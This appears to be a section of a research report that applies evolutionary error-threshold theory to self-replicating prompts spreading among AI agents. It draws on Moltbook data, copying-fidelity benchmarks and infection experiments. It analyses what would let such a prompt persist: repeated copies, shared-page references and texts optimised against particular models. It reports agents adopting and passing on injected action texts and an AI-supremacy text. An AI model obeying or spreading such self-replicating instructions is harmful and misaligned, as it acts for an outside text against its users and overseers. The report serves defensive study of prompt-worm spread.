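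For the real Moltbook, the researchers searched a collection of posts up to 18 March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and picked out 35,000 with phrases typical of self-spreading prompts, such as requests to repost or to change one's instructions. A judge model found about 2,000 apparent attempts at spreading among these, from some 400 accounts. The researchers then looked for related posts using shared links or names, shared ten-word sequences and similarity of meaning.

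In nearly every case, one account or a handful of accounts wrote most of the posts. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and to append the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven did. The invitation spread at most one step beyond the original accounts. A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to an exception, since some activity continued for a while after its main promoter stopped. But fewer than ten posts by other agents included its installation instructions, and human owners may have introduced it to their agents, since it was also popular among people online.

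Exact copies were nevertheless common on the site. According to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), 34.1 percent of messages were exact duplicates, while near-duplicates and paraphrases were rare. Faithful copying could produce this pattern, but so could accounts that post the same template repeatedly, and the search by Papadopoulos and colleagues found such accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that the site's most dramatic content, including the religion, came overwhelmingly from agents with strong signs of human prompting. It also found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents happened because one of them came across a new post. A spammer on such a site can reach most readers directly and has little need for a text that replicates.

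Measuring fidelity from duplicates requires knowing which post each copy came from. Facebook had this data for human users, from the years when they copied posts by hand.

### Posts that people copied by hand

In *Information Evolution in Social Networks* (2014), Adamic, Lento and colleagues followed 4,087 Facebook posts that people copied into their own status updates more than 460 million times in all between April 2009 and October 2011. The site then had no button that duplicated a post exactly. Nearly all the posts asked readers to copy, paste or repost them. The researchers traced each copy to the most similar version that a friend had posted earlier, and defined the mutation rate as the share of copies that contained a new edit.

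One post began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and ended by asking readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day. One version produced over 470,000 exact copies, and the mutation rate was 11 percent. The probability of copying the whole text exactly, Q, was therefore 0.89, and an exact version needed about a 1.12-fold advantage over altered ones to hold its share (own calculation).

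For most posts, the altered versions did about as well as the versions they were copied from. A neutral model, in which every copy is equally likely to produce another, predicted the versions' popularity well. Under that model, the original wording of the health-care post would fall to 31 percent of all copies after ten generations. The number of exact copies could still grow throughout, multiplying by 1.78 per generation if each post led to two new ones (own calculations). The post flourished even as its original wording lost share, which was possible because most edits did not change what made people share it.

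The copy instruction was one of the few parts with a measurable advantage. Four phrases of the type "copy and paste this" occurred in over 200 different posts, and versions with one of these phrases had on average more than 1.4 times as many copies as other versions of the same post. This ratio is not quite σ, because it compares total copies over the life of a version, and a smaller advantage per generation, repeated many times, would produce the same ratio.

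These phrases also moved between posts. In 144 posts, some versions predicted that most readers wouldn't copy the text but a worthy few would. In 102 of those posts, the person who introduced this formula had already used it in another post or had a friend who had. A lineage can regain a lost instruction this way, which counts as back mutation in the two-class model.

Edits were most common at the beginning and end of posts. A four-word sequence in the middle of the most popular version appeared in 70.2 percent of the other versions, the first four words in 59.3 percent and the last four in 50.3 percent. People probably missed the beginning or end when they selected the text, or typed something before or after it. In the health-care post, the request to repost was at the end, where changes were most frequent. But the researchers had collected only posts that contained such a request, so their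 data excluded copies that had lost it completely. Like the chain experiment, the Facebook study included only surviving copies, so the true rate of damage to the instruction must have been higher than the measured rate.

A few posts had mutation rates above 50 percent because their text instructed readers to add something, such as their place of birth or the first concert they had attended. That one part changed almost every time the post was copied, while the text around it survived. These instructions were more controlled than the permission to rewrite in the late advertisement text, since they specified what to change and left the request to copy unchanged.

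In the Facebook data, slightly shorter versions of a post were a little more popular, unless they were so short that part of the message was missing. Adamic and colleagues compared length with popularity, not with the mutation rate, so these posts don't test the cap on length either. Across different posts, a higher mutation rate was not associated with fewer copies.

Comparisons between Facebook users and agents have limits. Most Facebook users pasted the text, so a computer did most of the copying, and mutations came from the users who changed it, by accident or on purpose. A language model has to generate every word again. *Memes Online*, by Simmons, Adamic and Adar, found that even quotations, which ought to change least, changed frequently when people copied them online, and that the likelihood of a change depended on the authority of the source and the kind of site that copied it. In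 the University of Michigan's *Facebook memes can evolve like genes*, Adamic said that the parallels with genes are convincing but that nobody can claim the two evolve in exactly the same way. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that users of modern social networks can now share a post without copying it, which removes the step at which the mutations arose.

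## Can redundancy protect a prompt against copying errors?

An instruction to copy word for word protects a note only while hosts follow it. Engineers who send data over noisy lines add redundancy, transmitting more than the message needs so that the receiver can find and correct mistakes. The simplest method is to send everything three times.

### What three copies cost and what they gain

Suppose hosts get one unit in 100 wrong, so u = 0.01. They make an exact copy of a 100-unit note about 37 percent of the time. If the note contains everything three times, L rises to 300 and the chance of an exact copy falls to about 5 percent. To persist, the exact text would then have to spread about 20 times as fast as its faulty copies, instead of 2.7 times as fast.

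But if a reader compares the three copies and takes the majority at each position, a unit is lost only when at least two of its copies are wrong. If errors are independent, this happens with probability 3u²(1 − u) + u³, or about 0.0003. All 100 units are then correct 97 percent of the time, and an advantage of 1.03 is enough. With σ = 2, Eigen's length cap rises from about 69 units of content to about 2,300, although hosts would have to write about 7,000 units to copy that much content (own calculations). Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, used the same principle in a small replicator that stored its control table in groups of eight letters, which software read by majority.

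Tripling a note may also make hosts more likely to summarise it. Suppose a host reproduces the short note 80 percent of the time and the tripled one only 50 percent. At u = 0.01 the tripled note still does better, giving a usable copy 49 percent of the time against 29 percent for the short one. At u = 0.001 it does worse, at 50 percent against 72 percent (own calculations, with invented figures). Redundancy helps when hosts copy everything but make many errors, and it can hurt when hosts copy accurately but tend to summarise.

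### Repair at every hop

The 0.0003 applies to one hop followed by one vote. After each vote, the host has to write three fresh copies of the corrected text, or errors accumulate. The table shows the same note over 20 hops without selection (own calculations).

| When hosts take a majority vote | Error per unit after 20 hops | Chance that all 100 units are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never (single copy) | 18% | about 2 in a billion |
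| Once, after the last hop | 9% | 0.01% |
| Every five hops | 2.8% | 6% |
| At every hop | 0.6% | 55% |

A late vote helps little because each of the three copies has by then lost 18 percent of its units, so two copies are often wrong in the same place. An early vote corrects errors while they are still rare.

Language models have completed a very long chain with repair at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a fresh model call received the current position and wrote out the move and the new position, which went to the next call. One miscopied position would have spoiled every later step. Software collected answers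 at each step until one was three votes ahead, and the run finished without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues calculate that if each answer is right with probability p, the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. This assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. If one answer in 100 is wrong and k is 3, the vote fails about once in a million steps, so a run of about a million steps would have about a one in three chance of being perfect. With k = 4 the chance is 99 percent (own calculations from their formula), so a slightly larger lead protects a much longer chain.

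### Who does the repairing?

In the puzzle, ordinary software counted the votes, but a host that receives a note with three copies has to detect the discrepancy itself and identify the original version.

Two copies of a prompt are not enough to correct copying errors. Cells have the same difficulty when they repair DNA after copying it, because they can't distinguish the old strand from the new one. According to *Imperfect DNA Repair and the Error Catastrophe*, the repair is therefore correct only half the time. If a host picks at random between two copies that disagree, the error per unit after repair is u(1 − u) + u², which is exactly u, the error rate without repair (own calculation). The second copy doubles the length without reducing errors, though it lets the host see that something is wrong when the copies disagree.

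A host with three copies can take a majority vote, but it may need an instruction to do so, and hosts can lose that instruction like any other. *The Error and Repair Catastrophes* models a genome with one gene for survival and another for the repair machinery. Any error in the repair gene switches repair off, and the organism then copies itself at the full error rate. Suppose that hosts without the repair instruction use the first of the three copies. In the example above, accurate notes then leave 0.97 good copies with the instruction and 0.37 without it, so selection keeps the instruction as long as it survives more than about 38 percent of hops (own calculation). This holds only if accurate notes spread better than inaccurate ones.

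Computer networks leave error checking to software. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), this is not enough for agents, because a message can arrive readable but incomplete or corrupted. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a stronger check. The sending agent writes the message only once, so the model's randomness can't make the copies differ, and software sends it over several routes. Just over half of the routes carry the full text with a fingerprint computed from its exact characters, and the others carry only the fingerprint. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of all routes report the same fingerprint. This protects the text between hosts. If the next host rewrites the text, the software computes a new fingerprint from the rewritten version, and the host's errors pass the check.

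Models repair some errors without being asked, because ordinary language is already redundant. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, cite Claude Shannon's estimate that printed English is about 80 percent redundant. Each letter carries about 1 bit of information, though a 27-character alphabet could carry 4.8 bits per character. *CL-SEC* (2026) uses this redundancy in radio links, where language models fix words that are still garbled after the usual error correction. But this redundancy rarely extends to arbitrary facts, such as which day the ferns need water.

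For the same reason, the closest thing to a test provides little evidence about redundancy. Zeng calls the wrong name planted in the briefings a "redundancy-free leaf error", because nothing else in the message implied the right one. There seems to be no published experiment in which models copied the same text over several hops with and without repeated copies. Such an experiment could change a name in one of three copies and count how often the next host restores the original. Until someone runs it, the gains calculated here describe what an ideal repairer could do.

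### Errors that hit every copy

Majority voting relies on independent errors. The table gives the error per unit after a vote when some share of the errors affects all copies of a unit at once, again for u = 0.01 (own calculations).

| Share of errors that hit every copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10% | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

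If even a tenth of the errors are shared, the gain from three copies falls from 34-fold to about 8-fold, and adding more copies can never bring it above 10-fold.

Models share many errors when they answer questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting didn't show which one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 2,485 pairs of models on a public collection of benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time, and more often if both were accurate models. Confidence doesn't help much in picking out the right answer either.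 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that models from different companies share even their confident errors, although that comparison covered only 46 questions.

A host that copies a note can see the correct text, so its errors could be more like random slips. The puzzle experiment partly supports this. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than expected by chance until the software discarded overlong and badly formatted answers. One step needed 18 rounds of voting.

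Hosts that restate a text are unlikely to make independent errors in each copy. The changes in transmission chains had a direction, so a model that replaces an unusual word will probably replace it the same way each time it occurs. A host that paraphrases may also read all three copies and write down a single interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, the next host will receive three copies with the same error.

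Paraphrasing can also remove the redundancy. Three identical sentences look like a mistake, and a host that tidies or summarises will tend to merge them. If one host in ten merges them, only 12 percent of chains still have three copies after 20 hops (own calculation).

### Repeating, restating, storing and receiving

Different forms of redundancy protect against different errors. Repeating a passage word for word helps against isolated errors. It helps less if the model reproduces the second copy from the first one it has just written, because an error in the first then spreads to the second.

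Restating an instruction in different words helps when hosts drop or misread whole sentences, because one surviving statement can be enough, even without a majority. If each statement has a 95 percent chance of surviving a hop and nobody restores the missing ones, a single statement has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 hops, while the chance that at least one of three lasts is 74 percent (own calculation). Organisms with two copies of each gene have a similar protection. Alves, in *Error threshold in the evolution of diploid organisms*, found that dominance, where one working copy masks a faulty one, can protect the original gene from the error catastrophe. Different wordings can also expose an alteration, since a host that reads "on Thursdays, the day after Monday" has a reason to suspect "Thursdays".

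Keeping copies in several files protects against deletion and forgetting. It does little against miscopying, because the same host usually writes all the files in one session, so a misreading goes into each of them. The software then stores the mistake as reliably as it would have stored the original.

Copies of a text from several senders are the most independent, but only if they have separate histories. Suppose three senders' versions share their first 15 hops and are copied separately for the last five. A vote can remove most of the errors from the last five hops but none from the shared ones, so the error per unit falls only from 18 to about 15 percent. If the versions had been separate from the start, the error would fall to 9 percent (own calculations).

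Having several senders also protects a lineage from extinction, even when the copies are inaccurate. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that in their coding team, continued messages could reinforce a text that an agent had already adopted. They also warn that once a sizeable share of a network carries such a text, cleaning the agents one at a time may fail, because those not yet cleaned can pass it back. The returning text may be worded differently from the original.

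### The hypercycle

Eigen proposed getting past the length cap by dividing the information among several short replicators. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) explains that division alone is not enough, because the pieces compete until only the fastest is left. In the hypercycle, which Eigen worked out with Peter Schuster, the pieces form a ring in which each one copies itself and speeds up the copying of the next. No piece can then benefit for long from crowding out the others, because it depends on them.

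In an office version, the fern note would end with a reminder to pass on the mail note, the mail note would mention the kitchen note, and the kitchen note would mention the fern note.

Silvestre and Fontanari (2008), in *The information capacity of hypercycles*, calculated how much such a ring can hold. There are n pieces, each with a share x of the population, and the remaining members are faulty copies. Copying without help proceeds at rate 1, and K is the strength of the help. Each piece then produces exact copies at the rate Q(1 + Kx), while the population as a whole grows at the rate 1 + nKx². In balance the two rates are equal, so

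nKx² − KQx + 1 − Q = 0.

This equation has a solution only if n is at most KQ²/(4(1 − Q)). Longer pieces have a lower Q, so the ring can hold fewer of them. With u = 0.01 and K = 20, it can hold up to 42 pieces of 10 units or four pieces of 50. As the pieces get shorter, the maximum total length, n × L, approaches K/(4u), which is 500 units here (own calculations from their formula). So the ring also has a length cap, and halving the error rate doubles it, as with Eigen's. Stronger selection raises the ring's cap more, because that cap rises in proportion to K, while Eigen's rises only with the logarithm of σ.

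Even this total is optimistic. With more than four pieces, their shares oscillate and come close to zero, so in a finite population chance can remove one piece and break the ring. *Error Propagation in the Hypercycle* therefore suggests that the gain in information may not be very impressive.

The other weakness is parasites, mutants that benefit from the previous piece but don't help the next. If a host drops the reminder about the kitchen from the mail note, the shortened note still benefits from the fern note. If it also spreads faster than the complete mail note, it will replace the complete one, and the kitchen note will lose its support. One alternative is to enclose the pieces in a common package. In *Preservation of information in a prebiotic package model*, the package is a vesicle, a small membrane bubble that divides in two, and copying works only if every type of piece is inside.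 But Silvestre and Fontanari point out that packages have the same trade-off between the number of pieces and their length.

A single file or message already keeps a prompt's pieces together, so they don't need a ring. Dividing the text would help only if a host could replace a spoiled piece with a good one from another sender, because selection could then act on each piece separately. At u = 0.01, a piece of 20 units needs an advantage of only 1.2, while the whole text of 100 units needs 2.7 (own calculation). But each piece would need its own advantage, and cargo has none. The copying phrases that Facebook users moved between posts could travel separately because they were useful to any post.

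### Shorter texts and copying by software

The opposite strategy is to give hosts less to copy. Cutting a note from 300 essential units to 100 raises Q from 5 to 37 percent at u = 0.01. Cutting words that hardly matter helps much less. If half of a 100-unit note is padding in which errors are harmless, hosts produce a working copy about 61 percent of the time with or without the padding (own calculation). The shorter note still takes less work to copy and gives hosts less reason to summarise. In one of Hintze's lineages, a story carried as cargo shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, so later hosts had less to copy.

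A long text can also spread without the model copying it. If the advice about ferns is on a shared page, hosts only need to pass on a short reference to it, and software delivers the page unchanged to each reader. The careful host, which gets one token in 500 wrong, copies a 400-token note without error 45 percent of the time and a 20-token reference 96 percent of the time (own calculation). With a shared page, Eigen's cap applies only to the reference, however long the page is. The one partial success on the simulated social network worked on the same principle, with software overwriting the agent's instruction file.

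This way around the cap has drawbacks. Hosts still have to adopt the reference and pass it on, so the extinction threshold remains. A reference usually fails completely if one character is wrong, whereas a sentence often still works after a small error. All readers also depend on the same page, so deleting or correcting it affects the whole lineage at once. If software instead gives every host its own identical copy, no single deletion ends the lineage, but a defender who finds one copy can search for the others by exact match.

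## Do more capable models copy more faithfully?

Redundancy matters most when hosts make many copying errors, and newer models may make fewer. To pass a text on intact, a host must be able and willing to reproduce it. Three studies from 2026 tested ability, and the Mind Viruses experiments show how much willingness differs between models.

### Strings that strong models miscopy

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on two tasks. In the first, the models copied strings of 128 to about 4,000 characters that used only two symbols, such as 0 and 1. In the second, they turned 200 to 500 readings from simulated physics experiments into a Python list. Only a perfect copy counted. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, even though the inputs fit easily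 into the models' context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50 percent.

If hosts make exact copies of a text half of the time, Q is 0.5, and a text with σ = 2 is at its error threshold. The longer strings therefore exceeded the maximum length for σ = 2. If errors are independent, the maximum length for σ = 10 would be about 3.3 times the length at which accuracy crosses 50 percent (own calculation).

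To see what made copying hard, Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus copy strings of exactly 1,000 symbols. They built each string by repeating a random block of four to ten symbols, then flipping each symbol with a fixed probability between 2 and 30 percent. Fewer flips left more of the repeats intact, and all three models copied these more regular strings worse.

The models may be able to copy more faithfully than they did in these tests, because Wen and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini. A model that reasons at length could check its copy.

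### Why next-token prediction does not guarantee an exact copy

During training, a language model learns to predict each next token well on average. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that nothing in that objective requires a long passage to be perfect. Even a small error rate per token makes a perfect copy of a long passage unlikely, as in Eigen's formula for Q.

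A language model has no counter to mark its place in the text, as a copying program does, so it must work out its place again at every token. Wen and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The model can locate the token at the same position in the original, which requires exact arithmetic on positions, or it can search the original for the last few tokens it wrote and copy what follows them. The second method fails when a sequence occurs more than once. Suppose the original contains "The ferns need water on Tuesdays. The palms need water on Fridays." A model that matches only "need water on" could continue with either day.

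Wen and colleagues conclude that models mix the two methods. They trained small models on the task and found signs of both in the models' attention, which determines the earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. This mixture explains why both length and repetition cause errors. It also complicates the case for redundancy, because a prompt that contains everything three times is full of repeated sequences. A host that loses its place might jump from the first copy to the third, leaving the text with one fewer copy but all of its content.

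Making a model larger does little to fix copying errors. Wen and colleagues trained models of different sizes to copy strings of up to 1,000 symbols, then tested them on strings of 2,000. With the usual way of representing positions, a model with 350 million parameters copied 14.8 percent of the strings exactly, and one with 1.4 billion copied 26.8 percent. They then gave each token a row and a column, so that each copied symbol was in the same column as its original, one row below it. The smallest model then reached 69.2 percent and the largest 100 percent. Scores on common-sense questions hardly changed, so copying can improve a great deal without the model becoming more capable in general.

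### Where the errors cluster

Eigen's formula gives every unit the same error rate, but models make most of their mistakes in a few places. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested whether models could find a particular passage and reproduce it exactly, using contracts, scientific articles, program code and random keys like those used for secure logins. For Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, they compared the model's score for the correct next token with its score for the highest-scoring alternative. The gap was large for most tokens, and errors occurred where it was small.

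Some of these errors were inside the passage. In one random key, the model wrote a lowercase p for a capital P but copied all the characters around it correctly. In other errors, the model stopped in the wrong place. It stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure, as if the full stop closed the quotation, or it continued past the end.

Randomness in the output explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests at temperature zero, and raising the temperature to 0.7 changed Qwen3-8B's scores by less than 1.5 percentage points. If a model makes errors at the same places each time, repeated copies of a text share those errors.

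Fragile places also make the first hop the riskiest. Suppose a host miscopies each of ten tokens in a 400-token note 2 percent of the time, and each of the others 0.01 percent of the time. It copies the whole note exactly 79 percent of the time. Once hosts have replaced the ten fragile tokens with more probable ones, which they copy as reliably as the rest, the figure rises to 96 percent (own calculation, with invented figures). Zeng's chains showed a similar pattern.

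Zhang and colleagues also built CopyGen, a small add-on that improves copying without changing the model. It detects when the model has begun to copy, proposes a stretch of the source to continue with, and checks it token by token. A learned correction raises the score of the source token where the model is likely to drift and lowers it where the passage should end. Averaged over three small models, CopyGen raised the share of exact copies from 51.9 to 70.3 percent and made copying about 15 times as fast. Training the models on the task helped more, raising the share to 91.3 percent, or 95.2 percent with CopyGen added. Adding a fixed bonus to every source token helped little, because scores alone don't distinguish slips in mid-passage from true endings. Fidelity therefore depends partly on the software that runs a model, so two hosts with the same model could have different error rates.

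### The length caps that the scores imply

Haque and colleagues tested eleven open models on lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, most with 28 digits. The models had to write code that contained every number, and each model had 200 attempts at each length. With 100 numbers, six of the eleven never produced a complete list. Larger models did not consistently do better. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 94.5 percent of attempts, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, succeeded in 66.5 percent. A DeepSeek coding model with 236 billion never succeeded.

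The table converts some of these scores into error rates per token and length caps, assuming independent errors (own calculations). It uses 11 tokens per number, as a vocabulary that groups digits in threes would need. For the scientific passages it uses 140 tokens, the median length that CopyGen copied in one go. If the passages were longer than that, the error rates would be lower and the caps higher.

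| Text | Model | Exact copies | Error rate per token | Cap at σ = 2 | Cap at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific passage, about 140 tokens | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.2% | 0.0018 | 380 | 1,250 |
| Scientific passage, about 140 tokens | Qwen3-8B, trained on the task | 94.5% | 0.0004 | 1,700 | 5,700 |
| 100 numbers, about 1,100 tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 0.0004 | 1,900 | 6,200 |
| 100 numbers, about 1,100 tokens | Llama 3.2 3B | 94.5% | 0.00005 | 13,500 | 45,000 |
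| 100 numbers, about 1,100 tokens | gpt-oss 20B | 99% | 0.000009 | 77,000 | 250,000 |

The largest caps in the table are not credible. If its error rate were constant, gpt-oss 20B would have copied 300 numbers perfectly about 97 percent of the time (own calculation). But none of the eleven models produced a perfect list of 300 or 500 numbers in 4,400 attempts, including gpt-oss 120B, which had made no mistakes with 100 numbers.

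For the two best models, the cause was probably a limit on output length. The best run of gpt-oss 120B contained 269 numbers from the list of 300 and 271 from the list of 500, and gpt-oss 20B stopped at similar points (265 and 259). Haque and colleagues also suspect a limit but could not prove it. In another kind of failure, the output looked like code but contained none of the numbers. This happened in 45 percent of all runs with 300 numbers and 56.5 percent of those with 500.

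The accuracy of Wen and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model with ordinary positions dropped similarly sharply. It copied 99.6 percent of strings at 1,000 symbols and 26.8 percent at 2,000. The first score implies a cap of about 170,000 symbols at σ = 2, and the second a cap of about 1,050 (own calculations). A cap estimated from short texts is therefore safe to use only for texts of about the same length. The error rate rises beyond some length, so the real cap may be much lower than ln σ / u calculated from short texts.

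### Ordinary prose

Notes and messages are easier to copy than long strings of zeros and ones, because a sequence of several words rarely occurs twice in a short note. Random keys also rarely repeat a sequence, which suits the context-matching method very well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which failed on many of Wen and colleagues' binary strings, copied 99.2 percent of the random keys and 97.4 percent of the code passages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. With σ = 2, these scores would put the cap at about 86 times the length of a key and 26 times the length of a code passage (own calculations).

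Its scores on prose were lower, at 77.2 percent for scientific articles and 56 percent for contracts, but these tasks also required the model to decide where a passage ended and, for contracts, which clauses to include and how to fit them into a structured format. On the scientific articles, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did no better than untrained Qwen3-8B, while GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 80 percent. It seems unlikely that such different models copy words equally badly. After training on the task, Qwen3-8B reached 94.5 percent on articles and rose from 16.3 to 96.5 percent on contracts, so much of the original shortfall came from misjudging what to copy. A host that passes on a whole note makes fewer of these decisions, though it still has to separate the note from the surrounding text.

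Stronger models seem to make fewer copying errors in chains. In the chains of Zeng and of Cohen and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied almost without loss, while the fidelity of the small Qwen model and two Gemini models declined. If exact copies spread twice as well as altered ones, the two stable action texts in the Mind Viruses study had at most about one wrong word in 1,200, which puts the maximum length for stable copying at 830 words or more (own calculation).

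More capable models therefore seem to copy prose of a few hundred words more faithfully than weaker ones. There is little evidence about longer texts, and none of these experiments had the newest models copy several pages of ordinary prose word for word. Wen and colleagues ran their tests in June 2026, so the results don't cover later models.

Stronger models also damage texts in a different way. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), models edited documents repeatedly. Deletions made up 70 to 73 percent of the damage by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mostly altered content. A second analysis, which tagged individual failures, found a much smaller difference between models. If stronger models also tend to alter text rather than delete it when copying, their rare errors would more often leave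 a note that looks complete but contains a wrong detail, and such a note can keep spreading.

### Hosts that refuse

In the Mind Viruses study, how well the four action texts spread depended strongly on the model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 deleted the text from its own instruction file and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its standing instructions were blank.

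The experimenters had optimised these texts against Haiku 4.5, so other models may have resisted partly because the texts were not tailored to them. That cannot fully explain Sonnet 4.6's resistance, because new searches aimed at that model also failed, even for texts with harmless actions. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, both Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treat self-replication itself as a violation, whatever else the text asks for.

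Whether a model resists a text also depends on the content. In the team of coding agents, a text about AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Haiku 4.5 agents. A text about the welfare of AI systems spread in every model except DeepSeek V3.2, apparently because DeepSeek lacked the skill to write to its memory file. GPT-5.4 resisted a harmful belief in this experiment but passed on action texts in the other. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that capability alone does not predict resistance well.

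The short warning about self-spreading ideas had a much clearer effect. The researchers used a model's first draft unchanged, yet it stopped the action texts completely. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the text from its own instructions.

When the researchers searched for texts that could get past the warning, a few agents carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on, so the lineage ended there.

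### How an accurate host can end a lineage

A host affects a lineage by how accurately it copies the text and how often it passes the text on. The table assumes that each host meets four others and that σ is 2 (own calculations, with invented figures). The last column multiplies the number of meetings by the share in which the host passes the text on and by the copying fidelity.

| Host | Fidelity Q | Text passes in | σQ | Exact copies per host |
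|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and willing | 0.60 | 50% of meetings | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Accurate and willing | 0.99 | 50% of meetings | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Accurate and wary | 0.99 | 5% of meetings | 1.98 | 0.2 |

Wary hosts refuse altered copies as often as exact ones, so the text stays as far above the error threshold as before. But each host leaves only 0.2 exact copies, which is below the extinction threshold, so the lineage dies out within a few hops. Better copying cannot make up for this, because Q cannot exceed 1. At a 5 percent success rate, each host would have to meet more than 20 others for the lineage to survive, even with perfect copying.

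In a network where the accurate hosts in the table agree to copy the prompt and all the others always refuse, the lineage persists only if the accurate hosts make up more than about half of the network (own calculation). Replacing an old model with a newer one could therefore help the lineage or end it, depending on whether the new model refuses.

Refusal affects the error threshold if hosts refuse some versions more than others. Suppose wary hosts accept the exact text in 5 percent of meetings and a softer-worded version in 10 percent. Then σ is 0.5, and the softer version spreads faster than the exact text even with perfect copying. The softer-worded strains in the 20-hop chains may be an example.

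Hardly any models took both kinds of test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it miscopied long repetitive strings and mostly refused to spread the action texts. GPT-5.4 is more worrying because it was willing to pass them on. The comparison of hosts measured infections, not copying accuracy, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 also copied the texts more faithfully than Haiku 4.5.

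## What happens to a lineage that copies almost perfectly?

If every host copied a note exactly, the note would keep all its content, including its flaws. No altered versions would appear, so selection could not improve the note. Hosts that make many copying errors produce many altered versions, a few of them better, but further errors garble those few before they can spread.

The table shows both effects in the two-class model (own calculations, with invented figures). Hosts make 1,000 copies of a note per hop. By chance, one in 100 altered copies is an improvement, and the improved note spreads 1.2 times as fast as every other version.

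| Fidelity Q | Average wait for an improvement | Share the improved note reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 hops | 99% |
| 99% | 10 hops | 94% |
| 90% | 1 hop | 40% |
| 80% | less than 1 hop | lost |

The error threshold for the improved note is a copying fidelity of Q = 0.83. Lasting improvements appear fastest just above this threshold, but selection usually moves a lineage away from that range.

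### Why selection usually lowers the error rate

Organisms inherit their mutation rates, because genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair DNA. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, explain how selection acts on these genes. Even if a variant that makes copying more accurate doesn't help its carriers directly, they collect fewer harmful mutations than their rivals. In a lineage without sex, the variant stays together with every mutation that arises alongside it, and its advantage roughly equals the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation. Cutting that number from 0.10 to 0.07 per copy gives an advantage of about 3 percent (own example). The severity of the mutations doesn't affect this estimate, because a mild mutation does less damage per generation but stays in the lineage for longer.

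Beneficial mutations can instead favor a higher error rate, because a variant that raises the rate sometimes produces an improvement and then spreads along with it. Lafond and colleagues describe a laboratory population of the bacterium *E. coli* in which a variant that raised the mutation rate 150-fold arose after about 25,000 generations. Within another 10,000 generations, two further variants had each halved the rate.

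Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, compared the two effects in populations of 3,600 digital organisms, each a program of 100 instructions. They first let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per copy became the fittest, although fewer than 1 percent of their copies were exact (own calculation). When the rate itself could evolve, it ended far below that value, whatever the starting point. Populations that started with a higher rate evolved down past the best one. Their final fitness was almost ten orders of magnitude lower than at the best fixed rate.

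To find out why, Clune and colleagues let two otherwise identical types compete, one with the mutation rate that was best in the long term and one that never mutated. The type without mutations eliminated the other in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations put a lineage at a disadvantage in every generation, while a rare improvement may come only after the lineage has been eliminated.

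Mutation rates evolved close to the best rate only on smooth landscapes or where the valleys between peaks were narrow. On landscapes with wide valleys, a population had to pass through worse versions before reaching a better one, and the rates evolved to be much too low. This effect reinforces itself, since a lineage with fewer mutations is less likely to cross a valley. In contrast, *Mutation Rate Evolution* predicts that error rates should tend to rise in lineages without sex, because a variant that raises the error rate benefits at once from an improvement, while a more accurate variant benefits only slowly. Clune and colleagues reply to a similar prediction that it seems to assume a smooth landscape.

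### Why organisms still make copying errors

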